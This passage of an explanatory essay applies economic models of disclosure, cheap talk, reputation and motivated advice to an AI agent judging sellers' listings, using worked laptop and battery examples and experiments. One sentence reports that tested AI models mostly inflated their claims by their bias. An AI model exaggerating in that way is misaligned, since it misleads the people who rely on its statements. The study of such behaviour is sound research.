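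Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2012), in *Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity*, restate the equation for any distribution of quality and point out that t is also the lowest possible average among silent sellers, because hiding every certificate below any other cutoff, higher or lower, would give a higher average. So the agent is still assuming the worst, but only the worst that is consistent with some sellers having no certificate.

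Dye took q as known, and Gietzmann and Ostaszewski note that he doesn't explain how investors learn it. In the battery example, the agent could work it out from s, the share of comparable listings without a certificate. Since s equals √(1 − q), the formula simplifies to t = s/(1 + s). If 40% of listings have no certificate, the right estimate for each of them is 0.4/1.4, or 0.29. This works only if sellers already behave as the model assumes, and if good and bad batteries are equally likely to have been tested. If owners of good batteries are more likely to order a test, the right estimate is lower than the formula gives.

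Withheld evidence sometimes comes out later. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, show that when investors learn bad news from another source, managers may release something they had kept back, to show that things are less bad than feared. Say q is 0.5 and the agent learns from a recall notice that the battery is below 0.6. The correct estimate after silence falls from 0.41 to 0.25, so a seller who had reason to hide a certificate showing 0.35 now has reason to post it. If the certificate has an old date, the agent learns that the earlier silence was deliberate.

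The receiver may also not know how much evidence the sender has. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) models a new hedge fund that trades privately before it opens to investors, and whose manager can drop the earliest returns from the record. Investors don't know when trading began, so they have some doubt about what came before the record, however long it is. Managers sometimes include early losses they could have cut, because a very short record looks suspicious.

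Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, proves that a receiver who expects the sender to hold more evidence should respond less favorably to every message, not only to silence. He connects this with the "CSI effect", the finding that jurors who know more about forensics are less likely to convict on the same evidence. An AI agent could expect too much evidence in one market and too little in another. It might expect a laboratory report from someone clearing out a closet, and overlook the lack of one from a refurbisher that tests every machine.

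### What too much skepticism costs

Many honest sellers have no proof. Someone selling an old laptop from home has probably never had it tested by a laboratory, and an agent that always assumes the worst treats that person like a dealer hiding a failed test. This is the main objection to the standard, and it is a good objection to reading every silence as 0. The loss from doing so is easy to calculate.

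This comparison of three agents uses the squared loss from the battery model, in which an agent that reads nothing and always estimates 0.5 loses 0.0833 on average. All three agents believe any certificate they see, but they respond differently to a listing without one. Sellers know which agent they face and hide any certificate that would lower its estimate.

| q | Loss if silence is ignored (estimate 0.5) | Loss with the threshold formula | Loss if silence always means 0 |
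|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.063 | 0.057 | 0.167 |
| 0.90 | 0.046 | 0.019 | 0.033 |
| 0.99 | 0.042 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

When half of sellers have the evidence (q = 0.5), an agent that always assumes the worst loses twice as much as one that reads no listings. It does worse than reading no listings whenever q is below 0.75, and worse than an agent that ignores silence until q reaches about 0.86. Always assuming the worst is therefore a good approximation only when nearly every seller has the evidence.

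The threshold formula already allows for honest sellers without proof, so it gives an estimate of 0 only when q is 1. This answers the objection about accuracy, but not entirely about fairness. Sellers with no certificate have batteries that average 0.5, and at q = 0.9 the agent credits them with 0.24. That estimate is right for silent sellers as a group but too low for those who had nothing to post, and the agent can't tell by reasoning which sellers those are. It could if there were a public list of the laptops the laboratory had tested. The agent would then estimate 0 for a silent seller whose laptop was on the list and 0.5 for any other silent seller. Milgrom's original model makes an equivalent assumption, that the buyer can verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know".

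### When proof costs money

Suppose every seller knows its battery's capacity but has to pay $100 to prove it, and the agent pays $1,000 times its estimate. Proof now costs 0.1 on the battery scale. A seller at the disclosure threshold T gets T − 0.1 by proving its capacity and T/2 by staying silent, since silent sellers' batteries are spread evenly between 0 and T. The two payoffs are equal at the threshold, so T = 0.2 and the agent estimates a silent seller's battery at 0.1.

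With quality spread evenly like this, the estimate after silence equals the cost of proof, so it would be 0.3 for a $300 test. If the test cost $500 or more, nobody would pay for it and the agent should stay at 0.5. An agent should therefore hold a missing photograph of the battery-health screen against the seller far more than a missing laboratory report. Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia introduced disclosure costs of this kind in the early 1980s.

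Grossman shows that a warranty can replace proof when proof is too expensive to provide. In the earlier example, a good laptop was worth $500 more to the customer than a bad one. A seller with a good laptop can promise to pay $500 if it turns out to be bad and expect to pay nothing, while a seller with a bad one would have to pay. A risk-averse buyer should therefore treat anything less than a full warranty as a sign that the laptop is bad, as long as faults are easy to establish after the sale and the buyer can't cause them.

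### When the agent can only buy or pass

Unraveling also relies on sellers gaining from every small rise in the agent's estimate. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, explain why this can fail if the receiver has only a few possible actions. Once a listing is good enough to make the sale, its seller has no reason to prove more.

In a case equivalent to an example in Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), *Withholding Verifiable Information*, an agent buys a battery only if it estimates the quality at 0.75 or above, and every seller can prove its battery's quality for free. Every seller above 0.5 posts proof that its battery is "at least 0.5". These batteries average exactly 0.75, so the agent buys, and half of its purchases are batteries it would have refused had it known their true quality. A seller at 0.9 doesn't object to being grouped with one at 0.55, because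 both make the sale.

This is an equilibrium, but so is full disclosure, which is better for the agent. If the agent reads "at least 0.5" as 0.5 and declines, it gives up only purchases that break even on average. Once sellers come to expect this, those above 0.75 have to prove it to make a sale, and the agent buys only batteries worth having.

But if the agent would buy at any estimate above 0.4, every seller can stay silent. The agent estimates 0.5, buys, and learns nothing from the silence. A missing certificate is most informative when the seller needed one to make the sale.

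### Checking one claim out of several

An agent rarely has time to verify a whole listing. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a speaker who makes claims about two facts and a listener who can check only one of them. Suppose the facts are the quality of a laptop's battery and the quality of its screen, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the laptop is worth buying if the two add up to at least 1. If the agent ignores the seller, checks the battery and buys when it is at least 1/2, it makes the wrong decision a quarter of the time.

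The agent can do better by asking the seller which part to inspect and buying only if that part scores at least 2/3. This lowers the error rate to a sixth, and Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule can improve on it. The threshold has to be higher than 1/2 because the seller will point to the stronger part. If that part scores exactly 2/3, the other is equally likely to score anything below 2/3, so it has an even chance of reaching the 1/3 the laptop needs. If the agent let the seller choose but kept the threshold at 1/2, the error rate would return to a quarter.

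*Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2020) explains that, in theory, the agent's best equilibrium payoff is the same whether the agent or the seller controls the check. In the paper's experiment with human players, senders who controlled the check typically revealed their stronger fact and exaggerated the weaker one.

Milgrom's model covers longer lists, where the buyer can take in only some of the evidence. The seller shows its best results, and the buyer assumes that everything else is no better than the worst result shown. Suppose a laptop has ten independent test scores, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the listing has room for only three, so the seller shows 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80. The other seven are below 0.80 and should average 0.40, so the buyer should expect an overall average of about 0.55. A reader who took the three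 scores as typical would estimate 0.88, while one who set every missing score to 0 would estimate 0.27.

### Why an unchecked claim can deserve belief

A claim the agent could have checked deserves more weight than one it couldn't, even if the agent never checks it. Glazer and Rubinstein's example with three facts shows part of the reason. Suppose a laptop has three parts, each equally likely to be good or bad, and is worth buying if at least two are good. The seller names two parts it says are good. The agent picks one of the two at random, inspects it, and buys the laptop if that part is good.

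Sellers with two good parts always pass. Sellers with only one good part name it along with a bad one, and pass half the time. After a successful inspection, the probability that the other named part is good is therefore 4/5.5, or 0.73. If sellers chose which part to show, those with only one good part would always show it, and the probability would be only 4/7, or 0.57. The agent inspects one good part in both cases, but the claim about the other part is more credible when the seller doesn't choose, because the agent might have inspected that part instead.

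Random checks filter out some liars in this example, but they don't discourage lying. The only penalty for a caught lie is losing a sale that the truth would have lost anyway, so every seller with a bad laptop may as well try. A real penalty changes this. Go back to the single claim "this is a good laptop", and suppose the seller earns $100 from a sale and loses $400 if the agent catches it lying. If the agent checks with probability p, the owner of a bad laptop expects to gain

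100(1 − p) − 400p

from lying, which is positive only if p is below 0.2. If the agent checks less often than that, every owner of a bad laptop lies, and an unchecked claim has a likelihood ratio of 1, like cheap talk. If it checks more often, nobody lies and the agent can believe the claims it doesn't check.

But an agent that never finds a lie has an incentive to stop paying for checks, and if it stops, the lies will return. In equilibrium, sellers lie just often enough to make checking worthwhile. If a check costs $10 and buying a bad laptop costs the customer $200, 5% of the claims are false. The agent checks one claim in five and should believe an unchecked one with probability 0.95. From a prior of 0.3, that is a discount of only 0.07. If a check cost $1, that probability would rise to 0.995, but the agent would still have to check one claim in five because that rate depends on what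 the seller stands to gain and lose.

The seller's unchecked claims are credible mainly because of the $400 penalty. A seller that can open a new account after every caught lie loses nothing by lying, so its unchecked claims deserve no more weight than praise.

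## Discounting by the sender's probable motive

So far, the agent has known what the seller wants, but agents often don't. The seller of a second-hand laptop may be a dealer who praises everything in stock or a student who would mention a cracked hinge, and their listings can look the same. Suppose that with probability q the seller is honest and writes "good" only about good laptops, and that otherwise the seller is opposed and writes "good" about every laptop.

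Both kinds of seller praise a good laptop, so the message has probability 1 if the claim is true. Only opposed sellers praise a bad one, so it has probability 1 − q if the claim is false. This gives

likelihood ratio = 1/(1 − q)

| Chance the seller is honest (q) | Likelihood ratio | Posterior from a prior of 0.3 | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
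| 0.50 | 2 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.98 | 0.03 |

Even when three in four sellers are honest, the agent should keep more than half of its original doubt. It can still act on fairly weak trust, because a q of only 5/14, or about 0.36, is enough to reach the break-even probability of 0.4. If the customer stood to gain as much from a good laptop as to lose on a bad one, the agent would need even odds. That requires a likelihood ratio of 7/3, so q would have to be at least 4/7, or about 0.57.

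For a single claim, the ratio is 2 whether half of the sellers always lie about bad laptops or all of them lie half the time. The two cases differ once the same seller lists a second laptop. If q is 0.5 and the seller calls both laptops good, the probability that the seller is honest falls to 0.08, because an honest seller would rarely have two good ones. Each laptop is then good with probability 0.36, and the agent should buy neither. A seller who calls the second laptop bad must be honest, so the agent can fully believe the seller's praise of the first. An agent can therefore learn about a seller's motive by reading the seller's other listings before spending anything.

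### Credibility built up and then spent

A seller that expects to meet the agent again has a reason to look honest. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a sender who becomes credible by being consistently accurate, and identifies when the sender benefits from using that credibility to deceive.

In a simple two-sale example, the seller earns $20 on the first sale and $200 on the second. Half of sellers are honest, each item is good with probability 0.3, and the agent buys an item only if it puts the probability that the item is good at 0.4 or higher. An opposed seller whose first item is bad could lie and earn $20, but the agent would discover the lie and refuse the second item. Admitting the fault costs the seller $20 but preserves the $200 sale. Opposed sellers therefore tell the truth about the first item, and the agent can believe the first claim outright.

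But the agent has learned nothing about the seller, since both kinds of seller would have behaved the same way. q is still 0.5 when the second claim arrives, and the right discount rises from 0 to 0.77. A clean record is evidence of honesty only if an opposed seller would have gained by lying at the time. A hundred accurate listings for phone cases are weak evidence that the same account will describe a $2,000 workstation accurately.

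In such models, according to Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), senders usually build trust early and then exploit it, which destroys trust permanently. This outcome depends on the agent recognizing a lie. Bénabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extend Sobel's model to senders whose own information is unreliable, and find that such senders can manipulate repeatedly without ever being fully found out. For example, if honest sellers mistake one bad laptop in ten for a good one, a bad purchase lowers q from 0.5 to 0.09 rather than to 0. An agent can keep updating its estimate of q this way, but it will never be certain.

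### Honest advisers who shade the truth

Sobel assumed that honest senders always tell the truth. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) questions this assumption. Morris's example is a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a bad policy. Saying so would make a policy maker suspect racism and discount the scientist's later advice on other subjects. The scientist may therefore recommend affirmative action just so that the policy maker will listen to that later advice.

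In Morris's model, a claim is true with probability 0.5, and an adviser has private evidence about it that is right with probability γ. An honest adviser wants what the decision maker wants. A biased one always wants the decision maker to believe the claim. They meet twice, and the decision maker learns the truth after each decision. In the second meeting nobody has a reputation left to protect, so honest advisers report their evidence and biased ones always endorse the claim. After an endorsement, the decision maker's probability should be

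(1 − q + qγ)/(2 − q)

When γ is 1, this is the same as the honest-or-opposed calculation above with a prior of 0.5.

In the first meeting, however, endorsing a claim lowers an adviser's reputation for honesty even if the claim proves true. Suppose that reputation starts at q = 0.5, an honest adviser's evidence is right with probability γ = 0.75, and biased advisers endorse every claim. Endorsing a false claim lowers the reputation to 0.20. Endorsing a true one lowers it to 0.43, because biased advisers always endorse true claims, while honest advisers sometimes reject them on mistaken evidence. Rejecting a claim raises the reputation to 1, even if the rejection turns out to be wrong.

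An honest adviser with favorable evidence thus has a reason to hide it. Morris proves that if the second decision matters enough compared with the first, the adviser conveys no information in the first meeting. As honest advisers reject more claims, the decision maker learns less from each rejection, so an honest adviser loses less by making a false rejection. Endorsements also become more damaging to an adviser's reputation, and biased advisers stop making them too.

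A purchasing agent should not automatically trust criticism, because a review site that wants to look independent may criticize a good laptop to avoid looking paid. By contrast, in the simple mixture, only an honest seller would say "this is a bad laptop."

Reputation also restrains biased advisers in the first meeting and helps the decision maker identify them before the second. Morris shows that these benefits may or may not outweigh the lost information, and that a decision maker might gain by promising not to hold today's advice against the adviser later. A person would find that promise hard to keep, but the designer of an AI agent could keep it by giving the agent no memory of past advice. The agent would then also have no record of who had misled it.

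These results depend on what the biased adviser wants. In Sobel's model, it wants the opposite of what the decision maker wants, so it would like true claims rejected as well as false ones accepted. An honest adviser then loses no reputation by telling the truth. Morris also notes that if advisers had perfect information and cared enough about the future, they could all tell the truth in equilibrium, because any error would expose a liar.

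### Inflated claims and how to deflate them

Many sellers fall between the extremes of honest and opposed, exaggerating but not saying whatever would sell best. They may dislike lying, fear a penalty that grows with the size of the lie, or worry that a buyer who believes them completely will expect too much. In each case the message is not pure cheap talk, because its literal content affects the seller's payoff.

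Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, consider a seller addressing many buyers, some of whom believe whatever they read. Take the number of hours a laptop runs on one charge, which has no fixed upper limit, and suppose the seller wants buyers' *average* estimate to be b hours above the truth, x. If a share n of the buyers are naive and the rest work out the truth, the average estimate after a claim of m is nm + (1 − n)x. Setting this equal to x + b gives

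m = x + b/n

If b is 1 hour and a quarter of buyers are naive, the seller adds 4 hours and advertises a 10-hour laptop as lasting 14. Sophisticated buyers subtract 4 and correctly expect 10 hours, while naive buyers expect 14. The average expectation is 11 hours, which is what the seller wanted, so it has no reason to change its claim.

If only one buyer in ten is naive, the seller adds 10 hours. Each naive buyer is deceived more when there are fewer of them, so as AI agents learn to discount claims, the people and older systems that don't may fare worse. Kartik and colleagues use this result to justify rules that separate a bank's stock research from its investment banking. Such rules protect naive investors, while sophisticated ones could interpret the recommendations correctly without them.

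A penalty for lying has a similar effect. Suppose all buyers are sophisticated, but the seller loses kd² by telling a lie of size d. If a claim is already inflated by d, raising it slightly gains the seller 2b per extra hour the buyer believes and loses it 2kd per extra hour claimed. The two balance at d = b/k, which inflation approaches for laptops well above the bottom of the scale. With a bias of 1 hour and k at 0.25, this limit is again 4 hours.

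Many scales have a top, however. In Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, sellers on a scale from 0 to 1 run out of room to exaggerate. Those with poor batteries make different, inflated claims, and those with the best batteries all crowd at the top. At a bias of 0.25, an agent can learn nothing from a single cheap-talk message. If lying costs the seller as much as an equally large error in the agent's estimate (k = 1), solving Kartik's equations gives these readings:

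| Battery capacity claimed | Correct estimate | Amount to subtract |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

*Bias 0.25, lying cost k = 1. No seller claims a figure between about 0.90 and 1.*

The agent can infer the exact state of any battery below 0.66 from the seller's claim, although among these sellers, only one with a dead battery tells the literal truth. The agent's expected loss is 0.003, compared with 0.083 if it ignores the claims, so it should subtract from such claims rather than ignore them. With k at 0.25, only batteries below about 0.28 are fully revealed, but the claims are still worth reading. Kartik shows that they carry some information whenever the bias is below k + 0.25, so any cost of lying raises the bias at which claims become useless.

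A seller need not have a conscience to behave like this. Kartik points out that a chance of meeting a credulous buyer acts like a lying cost, and Kartik and colleagues add that the seller only has to believe there is such a chance. *Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) finds that sellers transmit more information when some receivers are naive, though those receivers are deceived.

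An agent cannot easily know k. Human senders seem somewhat reluctant to lie. In laboratory experiments by Chung and Harbaugh, most subjects showed a limited aversion to lying, and decision makers partly discounted the experts' recommendations. Reluctance also varies between senders, and those who lie easily can hide it. In a model of repeated communication, Pei (2023) finds that senders prefer to imitate types with higher lying costs, because a reputation for being like them is worth more. The AI models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested mostly announced the truth plus b. In the formula above, this is the right strategy when n is 1, meaning that every reader is naive.

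### The rational vigilance model

An agent often faces advisers with mixed motives, who care partly about the customer and partly about a commission. Psychologists use the term *motivational vigilance* for adjusting how much one believes a speaker according to the speaker's intentions and incentives. *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication* (Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths, 2024) gives a formula for how much adjustment is rational.

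Let R_L(a) be what the listener gains from taking action a, and R_S(a) what the speaker gains if the listener takes it. The speaker cares about a weighted average of the two:

R_joint(a) = λ·R_L(a) + (1 − λ)·R_S(a)

The weight λ is the speaker's *benevolence*. At 0 the speaker is purely selfish, and at 1 it cares only about the listener.

The speaker then chooses what to say by imagining a *literal listener*, who takes every statement at face value and acts on it. Write π₀(a|u) for the probability that this listener takes action a after hearing u. The speaker says u with a probability proportional to

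exp{β · Σₐ R_joint(a) · π₀(a|u)}

The sum is the speaker's expected reward from saying u, and β measures how reliably the speaker picks the statement with the highest expected reward. At β = 0, the speaker picks a statement at random.

The real listener knows that the speaker reasons in this way, and inverts the rule with Bayes' theorem:

P(R_L|u) ∝ P(u|R_S, R_L, λ) · P(R_S) · P(R_L) · P(λ)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If the listener doesn't know the speaker's benevolence or reward, it averages over the possible values.

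Suppose an adviser names one of two laptops, A or B, each independently good with probability 0.3. A good laptop is worth 1 to the customer and a bad one 0. The adviser may also earn a commission worth 1 on one of them. The literal listener buys whichever laptop the adviser names. In the formulas, β is 10, the value Oktar and colleagues used in their simulations.

Take an adviser with λ = 0.5 and a commission on A. If only A is good, the adviser almost always names A. If the laptops are equally good or equally bad, the commission decides, and it names A 99.3% of the time. If only B is good, the commission and the customer's interest cancel out, and it names A half the time. The probability that A is good after the adviser names it is therefore

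(0.21 × 1 + 0.09 × 0.993) / (0.21 × 1 + 0.58 × 0.993 + 0.21 × 0.5) = 0.34

| Benevolence (λ) | No commission | Commission on A | Commission on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

*Probability that A is good after the adviser names A.*

A commission on laptop A makes the recommendation weaker evidence of the laptop's quality, because the commission could also explain the recommendation. Statisticians call this *explaining away*. Oktar and colleagues compare it with seeing water on a window and then noticing that the sprinkler is on. Rain becomes less likely, although the sprinkler has no effect on the weather. The commission is likewise unrelated to the laptop's quality.

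Benevolence protects against this effect. If the adviser earns a commission on A, the agent should buy A on its recommendation when its benevolence is 0.9, but not when it is 0.5. Advice against the adviser's interest is stronger evidence when the adviser is less benevolent. An adviser at 0.5 that gives up a commission on B to recommend A must have a strong reason, so A is almost certainly good. An adviser at 0.9 gives up the commission more readily, sometimes even when the two laptops are equally good.

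### Tests of the model with people

Oktar and colleagues first tried the model on 77 adults, who read that someone had recommended a credit card and might receive a referral bonus. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* reports two larger, preregistered experiments. In the first, 626 participants each considered one scenario, about a credit card, a house or a medicine. In the credit card version, the adviser was a stranger, a neighbor, a close friend or a romantic partner, and the bonus was $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that the card was much better for them than the alternatives. They also rated how much each adviser cared about them and how attractive each bonus was, and the researchers put these ratings into the model.

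Participants' average answers across the 16 combinations of adviser and bonus correlated with the model's predictions at 0.96 for the credit card, 0.94 for the house and 0.99 for the medicine. For individual participants, the average correlation was 0.60. Larger bonuses reduced belief, but less so when the adviser seemed benevolent.

These high correlations are weaker evidence for Bayesian reasoning than they look. A crude rule that subtracts incentive from benevolence explained about 32% of the variation in individual answers, the same share as the full Bayesian model, and scored better on a standard measure that penalizes complexity. The full model did better only at predicting how much each increase in the bonus changed a participant's answer.

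The second experiment, with 555 participants, separated the two explanations by linking the adviser's reward to the listener's. For example, the adviser and listener now split the card's referral bonus equally, and doctors received payments for treating patients successfully. The model predicts that a larger incentive will now *increase* trust, while the crude rule still predicts a decrease. Trust increased, and the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with average answers in all three scenarios, compared with −0.59, −0.21 and −0.49 for the crude rule.

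The researchers explained the link between the rewards and excluded 83 people who did not understand it. The result therefore shows that people can use a reward structure they understand, but not that they would notice one buried in the terms of an offer. No single linear rule fits both experiments, but people might switch between two simple rules, adding the incentive in one setting and subtracting it in the other.

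Neither experiment tested whether the participants' trust was justified, since there was no real card to check it against. Someone who wrongly believes that a neighbor is benevolent can match the model perfectly and still choose a bad card. The same limit applies when researchers use the model to score a language model that supplies its own benevolence ratings.

### Where vigilance and equilibrium part

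The speaker in the vigilance model assumes that the listener believes everything. The actual listener corrects for the speaker's motive, but the speaker never takes this into account, so the reasoning stops after one round. In an equilibrium, the speaker would allow for the listener's correction.

For a purely selfish speaker, the extra rounds often make no difference. If λ is 0, R_joint equals R_S, and the probability of each message no longer depends on R_L. If the two rewards are also independent, the message carries no information about the listener's reward, so the posterior equals the prior and the discount is 1. This matches the equilibrium result for a seller who wants the sale regardless of the truth. The vigilance model and the equilibrium analysis also agree on the honest-or-opposed mixture, which is the vigilance model with λ equal to either 1 or 0 and a speaker who makes no mistakes.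 Morris shows that the corresponding behavior is the only informative equilibrium when reputation no longer matters.

The vigilance model and the equilibrium analysis disagree when a selfish speaker's reward is tied to the listener's loss. Suppose one of two laptops is faulty, and a dealer earns a bonus for selling it. In the vigilance model, the dealer expects to be taken literally and recommends the faulty laptop, so the agent treats the recommendation as a reliable warning and buys the other one. But a dealer who expected this would recommend the good laptop, and the agent would then have to reverse its reading. At least one side has a reason to change unless the dealer's words carry no information, so in equilibrium the agent should ignore the recommendation.

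When the commissions on two laptops are equal and λ is 0, the vigilance model instead discounts the message more than equilibrium theory requires. Its speaker has no reason to prefer either laptop and names one at random, so the agent's probability that the named laptop is good stays at 0.30. Equilibrium theory also allows the informative comparison described earlier, in which that probability is 0.51.

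The number of rounds of exaggeration an agent expects can matter a lot even when the sender's bias is small. With used batteries and a bias of 0.05, a vigilant agent expects one round, subtracts 0.05 and learns the truth, except at the very top of the scale. In the most informative cheap-talk equilibrium, its expected loss is 0.0159.

Even if the seller learns the rule and adds 0.10, the agent's estimate is only 0.05 too high. The expected loss is at most 0.05², or 0.0025, still much less than in equilibrium. The seller has no reason to exaggerate further, because it already has the estimate it wants. An agent that always subtracts a fixed amount, even zero, in effect lets the seller choose the estimate. Kartik cites Wouter Dessein's finding that in this model the receiver does better by letting the sender decide than by relying on cheap talk, whenever the bias allows cheap talk to be informative.

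This works only if the agent sticks to its rule, because subtracting more would restart the escalation described earlier. A language model whose weights don't change may keep the same rule for months. That predictability does little harm when the sender's bias is small. But a fixed subtraction gives no protection against a seller who wants the highest possible estimate for every battery, because the seller can always claim the top of the scale.

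Blume and colleagues note that equilibrium theory does not explain how or whether players reach an equilibrium. The vigilance model avoids that problem by starting from the literal meaning of words, which leads to a single answer. That answer is right only if real sellers also reason for just one round.

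## Replying to senders as they actually behave

An agent can use a record of past messages and outcomes to find out how many rounds of reasoning real senders go through. For each message, the agent looks up the outcomes when earlier senders sent it, and acts on the average. If used batteries advertised at 0.9 have averaged 0.7, the agent should estimate 0.7. By this standard, a receiver is too credulous only to the extent that its estimate is above that average.

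If senders behaved as equilibrium theory predicts, the record would lead to the same estimates as the theory. The case for the fourth standard therefore depends on evidence that they behave differently. Most of this evidence comes from laboratory games that people play for money.

### What people say when exaggeration pays

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, had students play a version of Crawford and Sobel's game. The state *s* was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, each equally likely. The sender saw it and sent a message such as "The number I received is 7", and the receiver then chose a whole number *a* from 1 to 9. Their points were

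receiver: 110 − 10·|a − s|^1.4

sender: 110 − 10·|a − s − d|^1.4

The sender wanted the receiver to choose a number that exceeded the true one by *d*, and both players knew *d*. No two students played each other more than once. The possible true numbers were two apart, so a sender with a *d* of 0.5 has nothing to gain from naming the wrong one, and full honesty is an equilibrium. When *d* is 4, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which the receiver learns nothing from the sender's message.

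| Bias d | States the sender can separate in equilibrium | State–message correlation: predicted, observed | Message–action correlation: predicted, observed | Receiver's average points: predicted, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | All five | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.97 | 110.0, 101.8 |
| 1.2 | 1–3 from 5–9 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.92 | 95.4, 93.5 |
| 2 | 1 from 3–9 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.79 | 87.4, 83.7 |
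| 4 | None | 0, 0.39 | 0, 0.54 | 71.6, 65.8 |

*Predictions are for the most informative equilibrium. A receiver who ignores every message and chooses 5 averages 71.6 at any bias.*

Messages became less informative as the bias grew, matching a prediction that Blume and colleagues consider especially worth testing in the laboratory. But at every bias above 0.5, messages carried more information than the most informative equilibrium allows. Hasani Balyani and colleagues report that both patterns recur in the wider experimental literature.

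Better messages did not always lead to better decisions. At a bias of 2, the correlation between the state and the receiver's action was 0.62, below the predicted 0.71. Some receivers believed senders who were exaggerating, and others adjusted for exaggeration when the sender was telling the truth.

### Two scores for the same receivers

At a bias of 4, the first and fourth standards give different verdicts on the same behavior.

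| Message | Times sent | Average true state | Best reply | Receivers' average action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 2.9 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 53 | 3.8 | 3 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 80 | 3.3 | 3 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 84 | 4.1 | 4 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 332 | 6.0 | 6 | 6.6 |

After the message "9", the average action was 6.6, which is 1.6 above the babbling equilibrium action of 5 but only 0.6 above the best reply to these senders, which was 6. After the message "5", the average action was 4.3. That looks too skeptical compared with the equilibrium action of 5, but it was too trusting compared with the best reply of 3, because many of these messages came from senders who had seen a 1 and added their bias of 4.

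Cai and Wang also calculated what different kinds of receiver would have earned against the senders in one session with this bias. A receiver who believed every message would have averaged 58.2 points, one who ignored them all 71.6, and one who made the best reply to the senders' actual behavior 76.6. The best reply would therefore have earned 5 points more than ignoring the messages. The actual receivers averaged 65.7, about 6 points less than if they had ignored every message.

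This failure of the no-message test depended on the stakes. In two further sessions with smaller penalties for large errors, receivers facing equally biased senders earned slightly more than they would have by ignoring the messages (80.5 points against 79.7, and 86.5 against 86.0). In one of these sessions, receivers relied on the messages even though the sender's own information was sometimes wrong, so it seems unlikely that they trusted the sender out of deference to an expert.

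Practice didn't help much either. Over 31 rounds at a bias of 4, the correlation between message and action was 0.50 in the first five rounds and 0.56 in the last six. Cai and Wang contrast this with a 2001 experiment by Blume and others, in which receivers did become less gullible. That experiment ran for 60 rounds and showed everyone a summary of how other pairs had played.

### Level-k reasoning

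In *level-k* models, people differ in how many steps they reason about each other. A level-0 sender tells the truth, and a level-0 receiver believes it. A level-1 sender expects to be believed, so it adds its bias to the true state. A level-1 receiver expects this and subtracts the bias. A level-2 sender expects the subtraction and, when the bias is 4, sends "9" whatever the state. A level-2 receiver therefore ignores the message and chooses 5.

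In most games, these models start from a player who chooses at random. Vincent Crawford argued that in communication games they should start from an honest sender, since a sender who picks messages at random is already playing the babbling equilibrium.

Cai and Wang assigned a type to each of 32 students whose choices fitted it more than 60% of the time.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Best reply to actual opponents | Unclassified |
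|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As senders | 2 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| As receivers | 3 | 3 | 11 | 9 | 6 |

A few honest senders and several who exaggerate by a fixed amount are enough to make messages informative. But the counts of each type are approximate, because the higher types behave so similarly. Another model, in which players understand each other correctly but make random mistakes, also reproduced the main patterns.

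The level-1 receiver is the vigilant agent from the previous section, which expects one round of exaggeration. Against these senders, it would have averaged 71.9 points, barely more than a receiver who ignored every message. It would have discounted messages from honest senders too much and messages from those who always sent "9" too little. A receiver who knew the proportion of each type of sender could have earned almost 5 points more.

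### Proof and silence in the laboratory

When senders can prove what they know, people usually infer too little from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many receivers were not skeptical enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback. The senders seem to have counted on this, since how much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were right on average.

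In the example of laptops graded from 1 to 5, every seller has a certificate. If an agent assumes that laptops without a posted certificate are grade 2.5, owners of grades 3 and above will post their certificates and owners of grades 1 and 2 will hide theirs. The laptops without posted certificates then average 1.5, so the agent's excess credulity is 1.5 grades by the unraveling standard but only 1 grade by the record. If the agent learns from the record and lowers its estimate to 1.5, owners of grade 2 laptops will start posting, and the average in the record will fall to 1. With enough feedback, the record therefore leads to the same answer as the unraveling standard.

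In *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (2021), Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego compared provable and unprovable messages in one experiment with 384 students. The computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing its color correctly, while the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. Under one rule, the sender could say anything, and under the other, the sender could only reveal the true color or say nothing.

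Senders first announced a policy for what they would say about each color. In the condition closest to ordinary selling, the computer followed this policy only a fifth of the time. Otherwise it sent a message the sender chose privately after seeing the ball.

Fréchette and colleagues measured how much information senders provided by correlating the ball's color with the guess a rational receiver would make. Theory predicts a correlation of 1 when senders can't lie and 0 when they can. The observed correlations were 0.90 and 0.00.

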